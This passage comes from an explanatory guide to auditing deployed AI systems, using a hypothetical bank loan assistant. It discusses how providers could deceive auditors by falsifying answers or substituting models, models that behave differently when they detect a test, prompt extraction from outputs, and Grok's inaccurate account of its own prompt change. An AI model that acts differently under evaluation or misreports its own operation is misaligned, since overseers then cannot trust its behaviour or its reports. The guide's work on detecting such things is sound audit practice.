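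For the loan assistant, the auditor could run a lightweight check daily, run the full equality test whenever that check detects a possible change, and recompute the hashes on the last day of the audit.

### Commitments, attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

All these comparisons leave room for doubt. Three techniques from cryptography and chip design can give firmer evidence, at very different prices.

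The bank can commit to a particular model by hashing its weights before the audit and giving the auditor the hash. When the bank later produces the weights, the auditor hashes them again and checks that the two hashes match. The bank can't feasibly find other weights with the same hash. For short texts such as system prompts, the bank adds a long random string before hashing, because someone could otherwise guess the text and check the guess against the hash. This procedure takes little computation and proves that the file hasn't changed since the bank committed to it, but it doesn't prove that the live system uses the file. Finlayson (2026), in *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, suggests a law requiring a public hash for every deployed model, so that users can check that they are still getting the same one.

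Attested hardware connects the hash to a running machine:

1. The chip sets up a sealed area that the server's operator can't read or alter.
2. It hashes the software and the weights loaded there.
3. It signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The auditor checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of the copy, and sends questions over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area.

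This proves that the stated software and weights are running in that area, provided the manufacturer is trustworthy and the chip is secure. Somebody also has to read the software, because an attested program could still forward questions to another model. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip. Throughput fell by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. They didn't test models that need several chips.

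A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies the idea to training, defines such a proof as a way to convince an auditor that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For the loan assistant, the bank first commits to the weights. The auditor sends a question, and the bank runs the model and produces a proof that weights matching the commitment turn this input into this output. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights or rerunning the model. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer of the model, so that many machines can share the work, and links the layers with a chain of hashes.

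Such a proof is quick to check but very slow to make. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds per token on a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. Commercial models can be far larger. For example, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the provider commits to every intermediate value of a computation and then reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full zero-knowledge proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. Checking one path gives less assurance than a proof of the whole computation, but an auditor could check many more answers in the same time.

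Such a proof shows only that certain weights turned a certain input into a certain output, not that the model is good. It would be just as valid if fine-tuning had taught those weights to favour the bank's loans, or if the input included an instruction to favour them. A proof also covers only the answer it comes with, so the bank could use the proven model for the auditor and another for customers unless customers get proofs too. An auditor can ask for proof of a more useful statement, such as that the gap between men and women stayed below 5 percentage points on real traffic. Researchers have built protocols for proving fairness claims of this kind, but someone still has to choose the right claim to prove.

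### When the company knows which questions are the audit

The risk of special treatment is greatest when the company can recognise the auditor's questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then made the problem look smaller than it was.

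They also calculate that, to reduce the gap between two groups from $d$ to the permitted level $\varepsilon$, a company must falsify at least $(d-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$ yes-or-no answers, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the test. With 400 questions split evenly, falsifying two answers can reduce the measured gap by 0.01.

The bank's claim allows a gap of 5 percentage points between the rates at which the loan assistant recommends its loan to men and women, and the auditor asks 770 questions for each group. If the actual gap were 10 points, the bank could bring it within the limit by changing only 39 of the 1,540 answers. To detect this, the auditor can include questions whose true answers are already known, for example from asking them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the bank can't identify these questions, including 20 of them gives a 40% chance of exposing at least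 one changed answer, and including 100 gives a 92% chance. However, the loan assistant's answers vary at random, so one discrepancy wouldn't prove that the bank had changed an answer, and the auditor would need to find more.

As a remedy, Godinot and colleagues propose that the company answer a much larger set of questions and that the auditor then retrieve a few of the answers through an encrypted query that conceals which ones. They prove that a company then has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes the company easier to catch. The auditor needs the power to impose this procedure, and Godinot and colleagues developed it mainly for yes-or-no decisions.

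An auditor needs some outside reference to confirm that the system examined is the one in use, no matter how many questions they ask. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider an auditor who can query only an interface that the company provides for audits. If the company connects a fair model to that interface and a discriminatory one to its product, every answer the auditor gets is consistent with an honest, fair company. Goyal and colleagues had the same difficulty in their substituted-answer experiment when the probe had access only to predictions.

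Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the audit interface with a second source that the company doesn't control. The two needn't match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would disagree if the company were honest. In a simulation on census data, cross-checking 127 of 750 queries detected manipulation 70% of the time. The expected rate of disagreement must not come from the company, which could inflate it to cover its manipulation. For the loan assistant, the second source could be conversations that real customers save and pass to the consumer group.

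A reference is much less useful if the company has it too. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that a company can always find answers that look both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor will accept as plausible. The auditor should therefore keep the saved conversations private until the test is over.

A company could answer honestly during the audit, then change its model while keeping the same answers to the old questions. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling. The audited answers then don't limit how the model answers other questions. Large language models are very flexible, so an auditor of the loan assistant should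 keep asking new, randomly chosen questions after the audit ends.

A model can also behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it. Ferrara argues that training alone can cause this, and cites a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.83. The hashes would still match and the attestation would still be genuine, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour. Ferrara suggests varying one possible cue at a time, such as the format of the question or a mention of monitoring, to see whether the answers change. The auditor of the loan assistant could take real customers' questions, remove the personal details, and compare the assistant's answers to them with its answers to the auditor's own test questions about the same loans.

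## Examining architecture, system prompts and routing

Once the auditor is satisfied that the copy matches the live assistant, the easiest parts to examine are usually the hand-written instructions, settings and rules around the model. An auditor can read most of them in a few days, and a single line can cause a lot of bad behaviour.

### What to ask the bank for

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
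|---|---|---|
| System diagram | Which components exist, who runs them and in what order they act | Whether the live system still works that way |
| Configuration files | The model version, temperature and length limits | Whether other software overrides them |
| Prompt history, with the code that assembles the prompt | Any instruction to favour the bank's loans, and its dates | How closely the model follows it |
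| Routing rules | Which customers or questions get a weaker model | How often each rule applies in practice |
| Filter thresholds | Which drafts the filter blocks | How many customers this affects |
| Memory and tool settings | What the assistant may store about a customer, and which tools it may use | Whether it actually stores or uses them |
| Change log | What changed shortly before the behaviour did | Which of several changes was responsible |

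Some of these records matter for reasons that aren't obvious. For example, the bank might set its output filter to block drafts containing interest rates it can't verify. The bank can always verify its own rates, so the filter would mostly block recommendations of rivals' loans, even though nobody intended any favouritism.

Auditors can use the dates in a change log to rule out possible causes of a problem. In mid-April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had responded to complaints about the tool by pointing to a February feature that let the model decide how much to reason, and to a lower default for reasoning effort from early March. Anthropic's full account later that month listed the lower default as a cause, but not the February feature. It also listed the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, which dated from 26 March, and the prompt line on shorter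 replies, from 16 April. Complaints were already arriving in early March, so neither the bug nor the prompt line could explain the first ones.

The prompt history has to include the code that assembles the prompt, because the file called "system prompt" may not contain everything the model receives. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m., bypassing the normal review. xAI started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could check every change.

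Two months later Grok praised Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a line in the published prompt, added over the 4 July weekend, that told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI investigated and blamed other instructions. An update to a separate piece of code had added outdated instructions to Grok's input for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of the three lines that xAI identified as harmful told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts.

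The published line may also have contributed, and the explanation comes from xAI itself. But an auditor who read only the GitHub file would have missed the instructions that xAI blamed. An auditor who examined only Grok's outputs would have established that it was posting antisemitic material, and might well have concluded that the model needed retraining.

### Tracing one request

To see everything the model receives, the auditor can follow a single request through the system.

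1. Ask the question about the £8,000 roof through the bank's website, using an ordinary customer account, and note the time and the request's ID.
2. Collect every log entry with that ID: the router's choice, the complete input to the model, any tool calls, the first draft, the filter's decision and the final answer.
3. Match the entries to the system diagram. If a component on the diagram has no entry, it may not have run. If an entry comes from a component that isn't on the diagram, the bank has to explain it.
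4. Repeat this for the phone app, a long conversation, a returning customer and a busy evening.

Repeating the trace is important because some faults occur only in particular circumstances. The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning affected only sessions idle for more than an hour, so a trace of a new conversation would have looked normal. In the affected sessions, the software cleared old reasoning on every later turn instead of just once. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug partly because an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions.

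Tool calls can explain answers that otherwise look like the model's own opinions. According to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI found that when someone asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said on the topic. Someone reading only the answer might not suspect this, but the search would appear in the tool log.

The trace should also record which model the customer or software requested and which model answered, with exact versions. A product name isn't enough, because it can cover different versions at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) states that, from 6 August 2026, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" covered a new version in ChatGPT and an older one in two other products.

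Later that month, users complained on OpenAI's forum that ChatGPT was answering with a weaker model than the one they had selected. One user in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* posted a record in which GPT-5.5-mini had answered a request for GPT-5.6, with no notice on the screen. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a user reported that such answers still carried the label "5.6 Sol used". A reply there, apparently from OpenAI's staff, said that access to some models can depend on an account's activity. A user in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?* wrote that OpenAI had also acknowledged a fault affecting about 3% of turns on its Pro and Thinking settings. These are mostly users' reports, but they are a good reason to trace requests from several accounts, because a new account that the bank has set up for the auditor may be treated differently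 from a real customer's.

A single trace shows what happened once, so the auditor should also count log entries over a longer period. Suppose the loan assistant gave 100,000 answers about loans in March, but the filter logged only 61,000 checks. Then the other 39,000 answers either skipped the filter or were checked without being logged.

### Why the assistant's own account isn't enough

Asking the assistant what it did is quicker but unreliable, because a language model normally has no access to records of its own operation unless the software puts them in its input. After the May incident, Grok told a user that "some rogue employee at xAI" had changed its prompts, according to VentureBeat. xAI had not said in its statement who made the change, and Grok may have been repeating what people were posting on X.

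In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) compared a chatbot's description of itself with its records. They had built Lita, a Japanese-speaking companion that nine of their colleagues used for about a month. Lita had a memory for facts about each user, another for the user's habits, and a kind of diary of its own changes. The researchers took seven statements about Lita's character from the diary, asked the colleagues whether they agreed, and checked the logs and source code to see whether the memories had worked.

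The memory for facts had worked, and all 253 facts survived. The other two memories had never built up knowledge as the researchers intended. The software should have compared each new observation with earlier ones and, when it found a match, raised the earlier one's confidence score, which started at 0.3, by 0.1. To find matches, it split entries at the spaces and looked for three words in common. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't normally put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and never found a match. After 586 entries, every score was still 0.3.

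This fault also affected what Lita deleted. When a store was full, the software was supposed to delete the entry with the lowest confidence score, but since all the scores were equal, it deleted the oldest. It discarded 73.6% of its observations about users' habits. Lita kept only 12 of 61 observations about the person who wrote to it most, and 10 of 15 about the person who wrote least.

Users couldn't easily have noticed this. They rated Lita's memory of past conversations at 67% of the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50%, though only one of the nine agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations. They could ask for a list of what Lita had stored about them, but the list didn't show what the software had thrown away. Even Ikeda, who had used the diary to prepare the seven statements, didn't discover the fault until an audit four months later.

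The study was small, and the ratings were anonymous, so nobody could compare a person's rating with that person's logs. The logs contradict the claim that the intended mechanism ran, but Lita still used the observations it had kept and may have understood something about its users from them. Ikeda and Ishikawa therefore leave the broader claim about understanding unresolved.

An auditor can apply the same check to the loan assistant. If the assistant's reply to a customer includes "I've checked this recommendation for fairness", the auditor should look up that request and see whether any fairness check ran.

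### Switching off one component at a time

Logs show which components ran but not how much each one affected the answers. To measure that, the auditor changes one component on the separate copy, keeps everything else the same, and repeats the questions. The auditor can delete a line from the prompt, send every question to the same model, let all drafts through the filter, or start every conversation with an empty memory. The system can't run without a model, so to test the model's effect, the auditor has to substitute another one, such as the base model.

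The table gives invented results for 1,000 loan questions. It counts the answers that recommend the bank's loan when a cheaper one is available.

| Configuration of the copy | Answers favouring the bank's loan |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 240 |
| Unchanged, second run | 229 |
| Without the line "mention our own products where suitable" | 150 |
| Every question sent to the better model | 233 |
| Filter off | 236 |
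| Memory off | 244 |

The second unchanged run shows roughly how much the count varies by chance, and the differences in the last three rows are no larger than that. But deleting the prompt line lowers the failure rate by 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points at 95% confidence. (Using the same questions in both runs usually makes the margin narrower.) The line therefore causes some of the failures, but without it the assistant still fails in 15% of cases, above the 5% limit in the bank's claim, so the auditor has to examine the index and the fine-tuning next. Changing one part at a time can miss effects that appear only when parts act together, which need a separate analysis.

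Small effects are easy to miss. Anthropic tested its prompt line about shorter replies for several weeks without seeing any harm. A later ablation used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 24% to 21%, an auditor of the loan assistant would need about 3,000 independent questions with the line and another 3,000 without it. Some of the questions would also need to be ones where the bank's loan isn't the cheapest answer, because otherwise removing the line won't change this count.

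When a component is broken, the auditor can also replay old inputs through a repaired version. Ikeda and Ishikawa did this with Lita's 184 diary entries, using another language model to find matches, and it merged 47 of them (26%). But two people who followed the same instructions hardly agreed on which entries matched, and estimates based on their judgements ranged from 38% to 63%. Replay also keeps the later inputs fixed, though Lita's later diary entries would probably have been different if its memory had worked.

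### Faults in the machinery that runs the model

Some faults wouldn't appear in the prompt or the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, so an answer in English might contain a word of Thai. The third, in a compiler that translates programs into instructions for a chip, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

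Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An output-only audit could easily have missed it too. Of 1,000 independent questions in mid-August, only about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. One auditor's questions might not have been independent, because follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the same server. An auditor who asked everything in one session might have found nothing wrong, or found that nearly all the answers were affected. The results also depended on where the auditor bought access. On Amazon's service the routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than 0.0004%. An output-only auditor might have wrongly concluded either that Claude was fine or that Anthropic had released a worse model.

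Routing logs could have shown short requests arriving at servers meant for long ones, and the change log would have included the traffic change of 29 August, the day complaints surged. An auditor with these records could still have missed the connection, since Anthropic knew about both the change and the complaints and didn't immediately link them.

The compiler bug was harder to find because its behaviour depended on which operations had run before it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. An auditor who turned on extra logging could have made the fault disappear. The faulty operation also gave correct results on ordinary processors, so testing the same weights on a different machine could have missed the problem. Removing a component can also mislead, as when Anthropic's engineers removed an older workaround that they thought was no longer necessary, not knowing that it had been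 hiding this bug. Tests for this kind of fault should use the same type of chip as the live system and its normal settings.

### What the network's architecture reveals

The architecture of a neural network is the number and size of its layers and how they connect. The bank might offer a description of the architecture as a less sensitive alternative to the weights. That description would answer some questions definitively.

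For a common design of language model, the number of weights is roughly $12Ld^2$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the hidden size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers and a hidden size of 12,288. The formula gives 174 billion weights, close to the published figure of 175 billion. The number of weights gives a rough idea of what a model might be capable of and what it costs to run.

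**Context length** is the most text the model can process at once. If the search returns 20 passages of 800 tokens each, the total is 16,000 tokens. A model limited to 8,000 could receive at most half of the passages in full, so the auditor would need to find out what the software cuts.

If the bank's loan assistant and sales-forecasting tool share weights, training one can directly change the other, which can't happen if their weights are separate.

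A system's architecture shows which inputs can reach which outputs. If the software never passes the customer's recorded sex to the model, the model can't use that record. But it may still infer the customer's sex from a first name, so the architecture alone can't show that the system treats men and women equally.

The presence of a connection in the network also doesn't show that the model uses it, and the architecture contains nothing about loans or lenders. A network produces gibberish before training, when its weights are random, but can give detailed financial advice afterwards with the same architecture, because its knowledge and preferences are in the learned weights. Fine-tuning usually leaves the architecture unchanged too, so a description of the architecture wouldn't show whether the contractor had taught the model to favour the bank.

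### What outsiders can work out

An outsider with enough logits can calculate the hidden size without the owner's help. At the last step before choosing a token, the model has a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden vector $h$. It multiplies this by a fixed matrix $W$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get the logits $z$:

$$z = Wh$$

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while $d$ is only a few thousand, so each list of logits depends on far fewer numbers than it contains. However many lists the outsider collects, at most $d$ of them can be independent, meaning that none can be produced by scaling and adding the others. The number of independent lists is called the rank.

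Take an invented model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden size of two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). The outsider can't see these or $W$, only the logits:

- (1, 2, 3, 0)
- (3, 1, 4, 5)
- (5, 0, 5, 10)

The last list is exactly twice the second minus the first, so only two of the three are independent. The rank will stay at two, the hidden size, however many more prompts the outsider tries. For a real model with a hidden size of 4,096, the outsider would need more than 4,096 lists to see the rank stop rising. Rounding makes the pattern inexact, so the outsider looks for the point after which any further independent variation is tiny.

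In 2024 two groups used logits in this way to recover models' final layers, up to a change of coordinates, according to a lecture by Finlayson, who worked on one of the studies. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the method harder to use. Many providers don't return token probabilities at all.

The hidden size is mainly useful for checking a model's identity. If the bank names a model with a hidden size of 8,192 and the rank stops at 4,096, a different model is answering. If the sizes match, the model could still be a different one of the same size or a fine-tuned version of the one the bank named.

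Outsiders can also learn about a system's settings. If a model is asked many times for a random letter and gives only the same five, it is probably choosing from its five most probable tokens. Finlayson warns that companies shouldn't consider their prompts secret, because users can sometimes get a model to repeat them, and researchers have trained other models to reconstruct prompts from outputs. A line the consumer group obtained this way, such as "mention our own products where suitable", might be incomplete or invented, but it would still give the group a specific reason to ask the bank for the dated prompt file and the logs.

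## Examining the retrieval pipeline

In the hypothetical ablation, 15% of answers still favoured the bank's loan after the prompt line was deleted, so the auditor next examines the documents that reach the model. Even with impartial instructions, a model is unlikely to recommend a rival's loan if it never receives the page on that loan.

### Following a document from the index to the answer

The auditor starts with questions that have known answers. A hypothetical test uses 200 new questions for which a rival's loan is the best deal. For each question, the auditor identifies the document that describes the loan and checks which stages of the retrieval pipeline it passes.

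| Stage the document reaches | Questions | Lost at this stage | Loss as a share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the index | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| Fetched by the search | 120 | 60 | 33% |
| Passed to the model after re-ranking | 45 | 75 | 62.5% |
| Used in the answer | 36 | 9 | 20% |

Only 36 of the 200 answers draw on the right document:

$$\frac{180}{200}\times\frac{120}{180}\times\frac{45}{120}\times\frac{36}{45} = 0.18$$

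Re-ranking loses the most documents, both in number and as a share of what it receives. If the re-ranker passed on all 120 documents and the model still used 80% of them, the number used would rise from 36 to 96. A flawless first search would raise it only to 54, a model that used every passage to 45, and a complete index to 40. These estimates assume that the other stages keep the same rates, which the auditor can check by bypassing the re-ranker on the separate copy.

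The losses are evidence of poor retrieval but not yet of favouritism. To test for favouritism, the auditor needs a second set of questions, for which the bank's own loan is the best answer. Suppose the re-ranker passes on 153 of the 170 bank documents that the search fetches (90%, also invented), compared with 45 of 120 from rivals. The re-ranker is then treating bank and rival documents unequally, but the reason may be innocent. For example, rivals' leaflets might be scanned pages that the software reads badly.

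To fill in such a table, the auditor needs a record from every stage, with request and document IDs that match across stages.

| Stage | Record needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Dated list of all documents, including deletions and failed uploads | A rival's rates are missing or out of date |
| Query rewriting | The customer's words beside each search the software sent | The rewrite drops a condition or adds the bank's name |
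| Fetching | IDs and scores of all candidates, and any filters | The search matches the wrong meaning of a word |
| Re-ranking | Each candidate's rank before and after, and the cut-off | A boost for the bank's pages pushes rivals below the cut-off |
| Model's input | The exact text the model received | The software trims a passage and loses the interest rate |
| Answer | The answer, with the IDs of the passages supplied | The model ignores or misreads a passage |
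| Citations | The links shown, matched to passage IDs | A link points to a page the model never received |

Logs don't record which passages a model used. In the hypothetical test, the auditor counts a passage as used if the answer names the rival's loan and gives its terms correctly. The model might know those terms from training, so a better check is to remove the passage and see whether the answer changes.

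### The index and the first search

The auditor needs a list of lenders from somewhere outside the bank, because nobody can find a missing document by reading the index. The documents that are there may also disagree. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe a way to find such conflicts. (Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual name for answering from fetched documents.) A language model breaks each document into small claims with three parts, such as "Northbank personal loan, interest rate, 6.9%". Software then groups the claims by their first two parts and flags any group in which two documents give different values. The consistency score is

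$$1 - \frac{\text{groups with conflicting values}}{\text{all groups}}$$

If the bank's index yielded 400 groups and 30 had conflicts (invented figures), the score would be 0.925. The list of documents behind each conflict is more useful than the score. Some conflicts will be false alarms, because the comparison ignores only differences in capitalization and accents, so "6.9%" and "6.9 per cent" count as different values. A perfect score wouldn't prove that the rates are right, since every document could repeat the same outdated rate.

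González and Díaz also check the retrieved passages and the answer separately. They tested 100 combinations of question and document collection, and the collection whose passages best matched the questions had the lowest average score for answer consistency. A search engine's similarity score measures whether a passage is on the right topic, and contradictory passages can both be on topic. Several answers were correct even though the retrieved passages conflicted. An audit of outputs alone would have passed those answers, although the next customer might get the wrong figure. The experiment was small, and the same language model wrote the answers and scored their consistency, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

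Some questions never trigger a search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 80 real requests to ChatGPT, which ran searches for 18 of the 23 commercial requests but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, a company that tracks how often AI answers mention its clients' brands, and the sample wasn't meant to be representative. If the loan assistant behaves similarly, it might run a search for "What's my cheapest option?" but answer "How do home-improvement loans work?" from its weights alone. The auditor should count questions without a search separately, or the table will show documents as missed by the search when no search was run.

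When a search does run, it can retrieve the wrong pages. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) recorded the links that three consumer AI products gave in reply to mental health questions. For one question about anxiety medication, the links included a dozen to the Mayo Clinic and one to Wikipedia's entry on mayonnaise. Another question, about diagnosing depression, produced a link to a perfume company whose name includes DSM, the abbreviation for psychiatry's diagnostic manual. These mistakes were harmless, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that someone could exploit the same weakness by publishing pages under names that resemble those of trusted sources.

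### Finding missed documents without an answer key

The 200-question test works only for documents that the auditor already knows about. An index may hold millions of passages and change every day, so nobody can list every relevant one for every question. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, offer a way round this. Their method, which they developed at JPMorgan Chase, looks for evidence that the search missed something:

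1. Run the pipeline as usual and keep the answer and the retrieved documents.
2. Have a language model list the topics they cover. The list includes topics that the documents cover but the answer leaves out, so that later steps measure only the search.
3. Have the model write five questions about relevant topics that aren't on the list. Each must contain a name, number or date from the original question or answer, which keeps it from drifting off the subject.
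4. Send those questions to the same search system.
5. Have a language model judge whether each new document adds a topic, repeats one, contradicts one or is irrelevant. Each added topic counts as a gap.
6. Repeat until nothing new turns up, for up to three rounds by default.

For the £8,000 roof, the first search might return the bank's loan and a page on early repayment. A follow-up question about £8,000 loans from credit unions might return a leaflet that had been in the index all along.

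Joshi and colleagues tested the method on public benchmarks with lists of correct documents, which they used only for scoring. On MuSiQue, whose questions require linking two to four facts, Re:CAP found 90% of the correct documents while looking at about 240 documents per question. The top 500 results of an ordinary search that combined keywords and meaning contained 77%. A search with a stronger model of meaning reached 85%, and its difference from Re:CAP could be due to chance.

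Re:CAP also recovered correct documents that a longer list of search results would have missed. On the benchmarks with a few correct documents per question, between 9% and 29% of the correct documents it recovered were missing from the top 500 keyword results. On TREC-COVID, a collection of biomedical papers, 48% were missing from the keyword results, and 21% were missing even from the pooled top 500 results of three kinds of search. Re:CAP found slightly fewer of the correct documents in TREC-COVID than keyword search (22% against 24%), but it also looked at fewer documents. It is therefore better as a check on a search system than as a replacement for one.

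Three annotators then read 123 of the documents that all three searches had missed, without knowing how Re:CAP had judged them. They judged by majority vote that 78.9% added relevant information missing from the original answer. The annotators agreed well (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Of 180 documents from live use, 73.9% added such information.

The method also ran on two live systems, with about 123 million and 70 million passages. It typically cost around $1.70 a question, so checking the 200 loan questions would cost about $340. But it found some gap for nearly every question on these systems, so the proportion of questions with gaps is a poor measure of whether the search is getting better or worse.

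Re:CAP can find only documents that are in the index, so it would miss the 20 rival loans that the bank never loaded. A more important limitation for this audit is that, by default, it treats several examples of the same kind of information as one topic. If the search finds one competitor's interest rate and misses nine others, Re:CAP may count competitors' rates as covered. Joshi and colleagues recommend a finer count where every example matters, so an auditor of the loan assistant should make each lender a separate topic.

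### Separating bias in the index, the retriever and the model

Knowing where documents disappear doesn't show how much each part of the pipeline contributes to biased answers. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments that changed one part at a time. Hu and colleagues varied the share of biased material in the document store and found that even a small amount could noticeably change the answers. Wu and colleagues swapped the components and found that both the retriever and the model that writes the answer were major sources of bias.

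Zhao and colleagues control what the model receives more precisely. They divide the documents into two groups, such as left-leaning and right-leaning, and set the probability that each position in the list of passages comes from one group or the other. The model then chooses between two answers that are equally reasonable. After many such runs, they fit a formula that predicts the bias of the answers:

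$$R_b \approx \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p\,E_b^{\,p}$$

Here $R_b$ is the bias in the answers, $E_b^{\,p}$ is the bias of the passages at position $p$, $k$ is the number of passages, and the weight $w_p$ measures how strongly that position affects the model. The formula predicted the bias of new combinations in 17 of 24 settings across four open models. Each position mattered less as the number of passages grew. Some weights were negative, so putting a passage from one group in those positions moved the answers towards the other group. An auditor therefore can't assume that the top passage matters most, or that an equal number of passages from each side will produce balanced answers.

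The auditor can adapt this to loans by choosing questions for which the bank's offer and a rival's are equally good, then changing one part of the copy at a time.

| Part under test | What the auditor changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Adds complete, current documents on rivals' loans | Retriever, re-ranker, prompt and model |
| Retriever and re-ranker | Replaces them with a plain search | Index, prompt and model |
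| Model and its prompt | Supplies fixed passages, half on each loan, in varying order | The passages, for every version of the model or prompt |

If, hypothetically, the assistant picks the bank's loan 70% of the time with its normal passages and 55% with the fixed ones, the passages account for 15 of the 20 percentage points above an even split. The auditor can investigate the other five by changing the prompt and then comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model.

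### Checking whether the answer follows its passages

In the invented test, the model received the right document 45 times but used it only 36 times. Researchers call an answer faithful if the retrieved passages support it. They usually check this by giving another language model the question, passages and answer, and asking whether the passages support the answer.

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, use the activations of the model that wrote the answer. They average its activations over the most important words in the answer to get a list of numbers, $a$, and convert the passages into a list of the same length, $d$. Then they measure the distance between the two:

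$$D = \sqrt{(a-d)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (a-d)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$, estimated from a small calibration set, describes how these differences normally vary. Its inverse gives more weight to differences in directions where they normally vary little. An answer with a large $D$ is suspect.

On medical questions, this method had an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.948 when GPT-4o acted as the judge. It took less than a millisecond, while GPT-4o took about five seconds. That speed helps when every answer must be checked while a customer waits. An auditor checking 200 saved answers can wait five seconds for each, and so has little reason to ask for white-box access just to use this method.

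The hardest errors to catch were partly supported answers, where the passages were on the right topic but lacked some of the evidence. For one model, AUROC on these cases fell to 0.84 when questions needed several facts. An answer about a loan could easily have this problem, for example if the passage gives a rival's interest rate but not its arrangement fee. The researchers made their unsupported examples by swapping or cutting the passages, and a live system's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

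Faithfulness doesn't rule out favouritism. If the model receives only passages about the bank's loans, recommending the bank's loan is perfectly faithful to them.

### Visited pages and cited pages

Customers and most outside auditors see only the links that come with an answer. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared those links with search logs for about 14,000 answers from the spring of 2025. The answers came from 11 search-enabled models, which the table groups by family.

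| | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Google's Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Strauss and colleagues think GPT-4o's record, the best on these figures, is probably misleading. The model appears to cite as many pages as it visits, but OpenAI seems to trim the log to the pages that the answer cites. As evidence, they point out that 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages that weren't in its log. Either the log left out pages the model had read, or the model supplied some addresses from its training.

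They call the difference between pages visited and pages cited "exploitation" of the websites. That is too strong for some cases, because they counted every page in a log as relevant, and a model can read a page without using anything from it. An auditor can't assume either record is complete, because the citations leave out pages the model read and the log may too.

The loan assistant could therefore show a link to an independent comparison site under an answer that it based entirely on the bank's own product page. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the link with the exact text the model received. Strauss and colleagues want companies to provide a standard record of each search, covering the query, results, re-ranking and citations. They say existing monitoring software can produce one if every document has a permanent ID. The bank could require these records in its contract with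 the cloud company.

### What audits of cited sources can measure

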